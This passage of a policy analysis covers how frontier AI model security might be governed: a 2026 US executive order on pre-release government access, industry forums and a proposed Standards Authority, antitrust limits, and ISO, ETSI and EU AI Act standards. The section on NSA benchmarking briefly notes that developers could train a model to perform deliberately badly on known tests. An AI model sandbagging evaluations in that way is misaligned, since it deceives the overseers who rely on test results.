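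The choice of partners has commercial consequences because early access to a powerful model gives a company an advantage over its competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the government could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. But there is also a public reason for the government to be involved, since a developer choosing alone would probably favour larger customers. Section 2 of the order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

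Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, finds two notable differences between that draft and the signed order. The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. It also named NIST's director as someone to consult, whereas the signed order goes through the Secretary of Commerce. The second change puts a political appointee with a wider portfolio between NIST's technical staff and the process.

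Sacks considered the shorter period decisive. In a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he argued that 30 calendar days would let developers take part without delaying a release, because they could run the review alongside their other preparations. He also expected the process to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Officials may intend to apply it that way, but the phrase isn't in the order. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed text was practically the same as the draft.

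### What is known of the framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it would not describe the framework or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details.

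Even those companies, which had commented on a draft, rely largely on memory of the final text because officials did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes a concern that uninvited companies might decline to join a process they know so little about.

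The best public account of the contents, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, comes from unnamed people familiar with the discussions:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither phrase has a clear definition.
- The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
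- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

The definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which envisaged a measurable cyber threshold. An exact classified benchmark may lie behind the vague wording, but one of Axios's sources in September described the definition as the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. If that is accurate, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies, and two developers with similar models might reach different answers.

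The limits on employees and the access logs come closest to a security standard and resemble the controls a frontier overlay would contain. But they apparently apply for only 30 days late in a model's development, and a thief could have copied a useful checkpoint months earlier. No auditor or cloud company outside the process can read the exact requirements, so nobody else can adopt them.

Excluding open models makes sense for protecting weights, because the developer is about to publish them anyway. It makes less sense for finding out what a model can do, since anyone could use an open model with the same hacking ability as a closed one. The exclusion changes little for Chinese developers. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models, and a source familiar with the talks says it relies on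 companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government.

In September the framework still had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models caused before release. The October practices on agent incidents have since provided voluntary guidance on this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the same on 13 October.

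### How voluntary the process is

The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the order. They are legally compatible with the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which restricts only what section 3 authorises, not the government's other powers. However, those other powers matter more than the disclaimer to a developer deciding whether to refuse a government request.

OpenAI had planned a general launch for its next release, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it introduced the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported, in an article that the Center for American Progress quotes, that the administration had approved a broad launch. No public rule required OpenAI to delay its release.

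The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank generally critical of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing. So does Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in Semafor. Their agreement carries some weight because their views of regulation are so different. Still, the evidence is one compelled withdrawal and one requested delay, both before officials had finished the framework. Two cases in a month can't show whether the government will treat every leading model this way.

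The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Developers would then at least know what the government can do to them.

A power to restrict models would not produce a security standard. A company that receives an export control learns that it may not distribute a particular model, but not necessarily which safeguards would have satisfied the government. Another company that wants to avoid the same restriction has no example to follow. NIST can describe the safeguards but can't require developers to adopt them.

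### The British alternative

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also depends on developers' agreement. In October 2026 it offered to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it did not want to mandate that practice. Under this plan, the institute would contribute what it learned from testing, a standards body might turn some of that into exact requirements, and someone else would decide whether to make them compulsory.

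CAISSI's guidance could follow the same route, but an American developer that receives a suggestion from CAISSI knows that another part of the same department has already forced a model off the market. The British institute's offer carries less implied threat, which may make conversations franker, but it also has less influence over developers. Most leading developers are American, and they will take part only as long as they find the institute's testers or advice useful.

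### A national security lead or a civilian one

One argument for giving the NSA the lead is its expertise. Its analysts collect intelligence on the states most likely to steal model weights, and its staff include people whose job is to break into well-defended networks. They can judge whether an attack devised by a model would work outside a laboratory. A classified benchmark can also include methods that the government couldn't safely publish, and developers can't train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on tests they have never seen.

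A civilian agency could borrow much of the NSA's expertise. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing with evaluators from other agencies. But the NSA would decide whom to lend and what to share, and it might keep its best people for its own work. The NSA also has a mixed interest in the results, because it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in foreign systems. A flaw that a frontier model discovers may be more useful to it unrepaired. A civilian agency without an intelligence mission has no such reason to delay a warning.

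Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Ropes & Gray point out that a classified threshold is set without the public comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting, and that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet it. They also warn that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency, and that their home governments may object.

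But putting civilians in charge doesn't guarantee openness. The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require secrecy for the rest of the framework, which the White House chose to keep secret. CAISI's own agreements were no more transparent about test results. A statute requiring publication would do more for openness than a change of agency, though the agency would still need to leave out working attack methods.

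A better argument for a civilian lead is that CAISSI's mandate covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall below the order's cyber threshold. The wording described by Axios's sources, "national security risks", might be broad enough to include such a model, but nobody outside the process can check. The government could add a biological benchmark, but the NSA would have no special advantage in running it.

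Recent appointments favour the national security side. The director of national intelligence heads the president's new AI task force, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The NSA's advantages help considerably with testing cyber capabilities and identifying likely attackers. They help much less with writing controls, because the engineers, cloud suppliers and auditors who have to read the controls mostly lack security clearances. The NSA could give NIST its advice without revealing the source, and NIST could publish the resulting requirement.

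## Industry forums and self-regulation

An industry body could make developers keep to a security standard, which NIST can't do. Companies can agree by contract to let an outsider inspect and fine them, and American stockbrokers and nuclear operators have long paid for bodies that inspect them. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the developers' current forum, has no such powers. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new body that might have them.

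### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, according to their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum's executive director still counted those six members in June 2026 in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The forum has a policy against lobbying. It has 501(c)(6) tax status, which is for business leagues such as chambers of commerce that promote their members' common interests, whereas a charity has to serve the public.

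The forum has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations over nearly three years, or roughly $3.5 million a year. That is enough to fund useful grants but not a staff of inspectors.

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum names a representative. The forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, and Meta's director of AI policy and governance, among others. People in these jobs can probably commit a company to a principle, but they would have to ask its engineers whether a particular limit on network traffic is workable. The founders also planned an advisory board to help guide the forum's priorities. Advisers can object to a weak recommendation but can't oblige members to adopt a stronger one.

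The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of taking safety seriously, and intends to contribute. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI, as the only major frontier lab outside the forum. That count leaves out other non-members, including leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, Mistral in France, and Cohere in Canada.

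The forum's security publications mostly give general advice. Meserole told the subcommittee that many important controls for frontier AI are ordinary ones, such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. He also summarised an FMF brief that divides an agent's security into four layers: the model, the software harness around it, the environment where it runs and the outside tools it can call. The forum thinks established controls work best on the environment and the tools, as it also said in its March letter to NIST.

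An agent is most likely to leak private data if it can read the data, read untrusted material and send messages outside. In the testimony, Meserole suggests that no single agent should have all three abilities in riskier uses. This is almost precise enough to be a control, because an assessor could check it from a list of permissions. But he offers it as one possible mitigation to weigh against usability, and suggests nothing as exact for protecting model weights.

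### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which launched in July 2024, has a broader membership. Its founding sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Cohere, the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia, the payments company PayPal and the security company Wiz. The standards organisation OASIS Open hosts the coalition, and engineers from other companies can contribute to the coalition's technical work in public.

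CoSAI produces practical guides and tools for organisations that build or use AI. Its working groups cover the software supply chain, preparation for AI-related attacks, the governance of security risks and the secure design of agents. For example, CoSAI has published guidance on signing model files, so that companies can check that nobody has altered a model they download. Signatures are useful to a company such as a bank, but they don't stop anyone from copying a model file, so they help less with a frontier developer's hardest problem, which is model theft.

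The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is more likely to agree on controls for frontier model weights because its membership is narrower. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has an open process, which makes it easier for outsiders to correct a bad recommendation. Neither body inspects its members' security.

### What turns advice into self-regulation

Suppose the FMF recommended that members limit the speed of every monitored channel so that a full copy of a model's weights would take at least 180 days to leave. A member that found the limit inconvenient could drop it without telling anyone. A self-regulatory organisation could make the same limit a binding rule. An inspector would measure the link's speed and read the traffic logs, a panel would hear the company's defence, and the organisation could fine or expel the company.

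The threat of expulsion from an industry body only works on companies that need to belong to it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, can use this threat because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Every operator belongs although no such law requires it, partly because the industry's mutual insurer takes account of the institute's grades.

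| | FMF | Proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI | FINRA | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Operating since 2023 | Planned | Operating since 2007, succeeding an older association | Operating since 1979 |
| Membership | Voluntary | Undecided | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary, but universal among US operators |
| Inspection | None, beyond evidence at admission | Undecided | Examines firms and can demand their records | Visits each plant about every two years |
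| Penalties | None | Not set out | Fines, suspensions and bans | Poor grades, pressure from other operators, higher insurance costs |
| Government body | None | None, according to press reports | Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals | Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and can shut them |

### The body proposed in September 2026

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA that would be backed by the US government and funded by the developers. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis has since given up running Google's AI work and is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

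Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive or agentic capabilities. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The requirement would cover open and closed models from any country, but not systems from start-ups or academia. Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with its direction, but in June he had argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

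On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of this proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to run the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI but warned that The Next Web had not verified the report.

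Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have preferred government backing. Li (李), in the Wallstreetcn article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report by The Information that the White House had drafted an order to create a public-private body. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

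Li lists four planned functions:

- support for outside tests of models before deployment;
- rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- detail on how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- a system for accrediting independent auditors.

The earlier commitments would presumably cover protecting model weights, since the July 2023 set included it. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing, but nobody had settled how CAISI and the authority would divide it.

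The group had also discussed possible leaders, including former officials of the Trump, Biden and George W. Bush administrations, some of whom had not yet been approached. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later.

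OpenAI has publicly confirmed only that the three companies are working on a body. Its reported name, functions and candidates all come from unnamed people. By early December 2026, no one had reliably reported that the body had launched, adopted a rule or hired anyone. The signatories of the White House accord have promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes a White House statement. Each company may therefore set its own standards before a joint body exists to write common ones.

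### Whether developers' knowledge and speed justify self-regulation

The argument for self-regulation depends on the premises that developers know the technology best, that rules have to change quickly, that every member suffers when one fails, and that peers can enforce the rules.

Developers know the most about their own systems, and FINRA and INPO show two ways to use such knowledge. FINRA has a permanent staff of examiners, many with experience in the industry. INPO adds engineers on loan from other plants to its inspection teams, so the teams include people who know how to run a control room. Most nuclear operators don't compete much for customers, so they lose little by sharing methods, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's training cluster would learn things that could help OpenAI compete.

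A standards body for frontier AI would need its own experts, as FINRA has. Hassabis wrote that such a body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for technical staff and computing power.

The delays to NIST's overlays show that speed is also a real concern, but supervision need not be that slow. When FINRA wants to change a rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the proposal for comment and normally has 45 days to decide, though extensions can bring the total to 240 days. Some minor changes take effect on filing. A frontier body under similar supervision might wait two to eight months for a new rule, which is inconvenient but tolerable for most controls. In emergencies, the law could let a stricter rule take effect at once and have the overseer review it afterwards.

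The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can revise its guidance without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval, which makes revision faster. The risk is limited because the commission's licence conditions stay in force whatever INPO changes. If an industry body for frontier AI could change its rules as freely, but its members had no licence conditions to meet, it could also loosen those rules within a week.

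### Whether members share the cost of a failure

This premise fits nuclear power unusually well. After Three Mile Island, operators expected that another serious accident could turn the public and the regulator against every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, takes its title from this shared risk. Operators also share the cost directly, since federal law can require each of them to contribute more than $100 million per reactor if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

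Brokers are less exposed to one another's problems. They pay into a fund that helps customers when a broker fails, but a scandal at one firm can also send its customers to a rival.

Frontier AI is somewhere between the two. The July break-in at Hugging Face led to calls for tighter rules on all developers, so it did some harm to OpenAI's competitors. But they could also use it to sell their own products as safer. No law makes Anthropic pay for damage done by OpenAI's agents, and the theft of one company's weights could have almost no effect on the others' businesses.

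Even a well-run industry forum would consider only its members' losses. Suppose a control costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a disastrous theft from 4% to 2%. The theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the other members a combined $1 billion, and everyone else $10 billion. The control saves the developer an expected $20 million a year, so the developer wouldn't adopt it alone. It saves all the members together $40 million, so the forum would reject it too. But it saves society $240 million, nearly five times its cost. These numbers are invented, but there will be a gap between the benefit to members and the benefit to society wherever most of the harm falls on outsiders.

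### Whether peers enforce rules against each other

An industry-funded body can punish its members. FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, have expelled firms and barred thousands of people from the industry. But self-regulation can also fail. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association had not adequately policed its dealers, who had too much influence over it. The SEC censured the association and made it spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years.

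An overseer doesn't catch everything. Bernard Madoff ran his fraud for years while both the SEC and the brokers' own regulator examined his firm. But the Nasdaq case shows that a second body is useful, because the dealers' association was unlikely to investigate itself and another body had the power to investigate it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant and shows the grades to the chief executives of the other operators, who have good reason to press a colleague with a bad grade to improve. It can't fine anyone. Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of this peer pressure. INPO had criticised its management for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism reached the company's board with enough force to matter only after the shutdown, and the company's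 two top executives left early in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a regulator had stopped the plant from making money.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues for this kind of arrangement in AI, where an industry body writes binding rules and the government can approve or change them. The article treats the FMF as part of the existing infrastructure. That seems right for the membership list and the working relationships, but the FMF would need new staff, new money and a different relationship with its members to become a regulator.

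### Weak rules and companies that stay outside

A voluntary body has to keep its members, so its rules may be only as strict as its most reluctant important member will accept. If five developers would accept the 180-day limit and the sixth threatened to leave, the body would have to either weaken the limit or risk losing the sixth. Hassabis's independent board majority would help, since outside experts have less reason to accept a bad compromise, but it couldn't stop a company from leaving. FINRA rarely faces this problem, because a broker that left would lose most of its business.

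Some forum rules depend more than others on non-members following them too. A member that caps its outbound traffic protects its own weights whatever xAI or Meta does. But if six companies have models of similar capability and one guards its weights badly, a foreign intelligence service can steal that company's model and get most of what it wanted. Reporting rules have a similar weakness, since the developer with the worst incidents may have the most reason not to join the forum.

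Supporters of industry forums usually argue that customers and insurers would favour members. This might work for an American company that sells to banks, but it would have little effect on a Chinese developer that gives its model away. TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A US agency could not easily do this either, although it could restrict sales in the American market.

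### The burden on smaller and open-weight developers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a security assessment costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year and 10% for one that takes in $200 million. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) cites a study that found 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the EU's data protection law. The effect may be smaller in frontier AI, where training a competitive model is already very expensive. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups would also help, but a mid-sized company with one very capable model would still pay almost as much as Google.

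A standard written for closed models would also require open-weight developers to keep protecting weights they have already published. A better standard would end that duty at release but still require testing beforehand, since nobody can recall a published model. Such a standard would be easier to trust if open-weight developers had helped write it.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Consistent with this, Cohere and Mistral joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in November in a declaration that commits them to common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed it. So companies outside the FMF will at least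 promise to follow a shared standard when they have a part in it.

### Antitrust

The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing on a common security standard can violate the Act if the standard keeps a competitor out of the market or gives forum members an excuse to compete less.

In the 1970s, an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices also sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a committee letter that made a rival's device appear unsafe, and his company's sales staff used the letter against the rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. The Standards Authority would face the same risk if a member helped write a benchmark that its own model passed and a competitor's failed.

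Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If AI developers agree to protect their model weights well enough that leaking them would take at least 180 days, each company is still free to do better. An agreement not to advertise or build stronger protection would be much harder to defend.

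Most of the recent dispute concerns a different kind of agreement, one to slow the development of frontier models, which Amodei called for on 12 September. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so harmed paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Stan points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

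AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

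Kanter's view seems right for most security controls. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as long as companies discussed technical matters and not prices, output or business plans. A rule on who may export weights fits that description fairly well, but a rule that delays every model by six months is closer to an agreement on output, even if its purpose is security. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the developers would have been in a stronger position if they had emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

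Still, companies have reason to be nervous. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and only began asking what should replace them in February 2026, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center. Meserole asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what developers may share. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to provide it. One is the business review, in which companies describe a plan and the Justice Department states whether it would currently object. But a favourable letter doesn't prevent a private lawsuit like the one in September.

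Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial antitrust protection in existing statutes such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that act, a standards organisation that notifies the government can limit its exposure to actual damages instead of triple damages, but the companies that take part aren't protected. To qualify, the organisation must follow open and balanced procedures and provide a right of appeal. This would give the Standards Authority a legal reason to let Cohere and Meta take part.

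### If no government overseer stands behind it

The three companies are reportedly planning an authority roughly like FINRA without SEC oversight. No outside body could reject a weak rule, hear a competitor's appeal, or investigate the authority when its members broke the rules together. The authority could expel a member, but that company could keep selling its models.

Antitrust protection would be weaker too. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a broker sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off his telephone links to its members without a hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 it held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. A frontier AI body that excluded a developer without agency review would be in a legal position closer to the exchange's in the 1963 case.

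Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Concern about White House control is reasonable after the administration forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fund the independent body and can withdraw that funding, they have a good deal of control over it, even with outsiders on the board.

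The companies could reduce the problem by contract. Each could commit to three years of membership, deposit $100 million against future fines, and agree that inspectors will publish any serious failure. A company could still break the contract, but doing so would be expensive and public. No such terms have been reported so far for the Standards Authority.

Contracts would not bind companies that refused to sign them, so requiring those companies to join would take a law. That law would probably also have to put a government agency in charge of overseeing the industry body. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body with that much power over a company's survival probably needs government supervision.

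California might act first. In November, its governor published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent verification, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state has already passed laws on verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. If it adopts the recommendations, auditors accredited by the Standards Authority may have to satisfy California as well, and the state would oversee that part of the authority's work even if the authority's founders did not want oversight.

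## Formal standards bodies and the laws that rely on them

Auditors need a written standard to check a company against, and in most industries a formal standards body writes it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards on AI and information security under the label ISO/IEC. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. The members of these organisations are national standards bodies, so a frontier developer has no vote of its own and takes part through its country's delegation. ETSI also writes European standards, but companies can join it directly.

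The European Union has relied on formal standards in its laws for decades, and its AI Act extends this method to frontier models. American states have tried looser versions.

### How the bodies make a standard

At ISO and IEC, the countries on a committee first vote on whether to take up a proposal. The default voting period is 12 weeks, according to Japan's national standards bodies' extracts from the 2026 rules (JISC/JSA, 2026). A working group of experts then drafts the text, and every national body can vote on the result. ISO approves a draft if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A six-week vote on the final text follows.

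ISO and IEC merged their procedures into one rulebook, which took effect on 5 October 2026, the date given to committees in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026). The rules cancel any project that hasn't reached the final vote after 36 months. A preliminary phase of up to 24 months doesn't count towards that limit, so a standard can still take five years to reach the final vote. A long-standing member of the ISO/IEC security committee expects the time limits to affect what kind of standards the committees produce (ISO27001security, *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*).

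The European procedure is similar, but larger countries' votes count for more, and a standard needs 71% of the weighted votes, as Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* explains. Countries are free to ignore an ISO standard, but not a European one. SBS's *How are standards drafted*, a guide for small businesses, notes that every CEN member must adopt the finished text as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

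ETSI has a quicker option, the technical specification. At least four members must support a proposal, and the committee that drafts the specification can approve it without a national vote, according to ETSI's *Standards making process*. Turning the specification into a European Standard requires a public enquiry and a weighted national vote, for which ETSI allows 90 days.

All these bodies revise their standards. They usually review each one at least every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks work on AI standards.

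How long a European standard takes depends heavily on whether it supports a law. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* gives the following averages for 2024:

| Step | Standard that supports an EU law | Other European standard |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts its request | 1.7 years | Not needed |
| CEN and CENELEC draft the text | 3.1 years, or 4.4 if based on ISO/IEC work | 2.6 years, or 2.7 if based on ISO/IEC work |
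| Bodies submit it and Commission cites it | 1.2 years | Not needed |

The Commission puts the average for the whole process at 6.1 years. *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026) disputes a figure of eight years raised in the European Parliament, but concedes that development still takes too long. It blames much of the extra time on the Commission's checks. CEN and CENELEC have an interest in saying so, but their drafting figures support the point, since they draft faster when no law is involved.

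### What the existing documents require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls to consider. An outside body can certify a company against the standard, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced its certification in January 2025.

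The certificate gives limited information about security, however, because each company chooses its own objectives within the management system. A start-up whose product reads invoices and a company that trains frontier models can hold the same certificate. If a developer had assessed the risk of weight theft, accepted it and documented the decision, an auditor might have no grounds to withhold the certificate.

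ISO/IEC 27090 deals directly with attacks on AI systems. The committee began work in 2022. According to ISO27001security, the standard gives about a page of advice on each threat, covering what the attack is, what it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The threats include model theft. ISO/IEC opened a draft for comment in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), issued the final draft in June 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026), and published the standard on 14 October.

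According to its scope statement, ISO/IEC (2026) provides information for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI. It is therefore more a reference for security teams than a set of criteria for auditors. A frontier developer's security team probably knows most of it already, but the developer's suppliers may not. A shared description of each attack would help the developer and its suppliers write contracts.

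ETSI EN 304 223 contains requirements that grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government wrote this voluntary code, dated 31 January 2025, partly to create an international standard. ETSI had a technical specification by April, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), and adopted the European Standard on 8 December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the standard and withdraw conflicting ones, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026).

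The code and the standard share 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to disposal of data and models. Several of the code's requirements are precise enough to check:

- Developers must keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them.
- They must separate development and tuning environments from other systems and apply least privilege there.
- They must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file, for any model components they share, so that recipients can detect tampering.
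- They must create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them.

The code is much less exact about model weights, requiring "proportionate protections" wherever they could be confidential. A password might be proportionate for a small model that sorts email. For a frontier model, the term could justify almost any level of protection up to RAND's highest, and an assessor would have to decide which to require. The code also lets organisations that deploy AI weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk, which makes little allowance for harm to outsiders.

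The duty to test also has a gap, because it applies only to models that developers release to operators or users. A developer could fully comply and still have no duty to contain an agent during an earlier evaluation, though the separation requirement might help.

EN 304 223 is still useful for some organisations. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists the standard's intended uses, including a hospital chatbot, fraud detection at a mid-size software company, a law firm's research tool and a technology company's new multimodal model. The first three organisations would benefit from a baseline that their customers recognise. For frontier laboratories, the standard is a minimum that most of the leading developers probably already exceed.

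### How the AI Act uses standards

European product law usually states a duty in general terms and leaves the detail to standards. The Commission asks a standards body for a text, checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, explains that a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. Regulators assume that the company has met the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but they must show that those methods are good enough.

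The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model falls into this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for such a model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so a developer can't tell from the phrase alone whether, for example, two people must approve an export of the weights.

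For now the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months, with comments from developers, governments and civil society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

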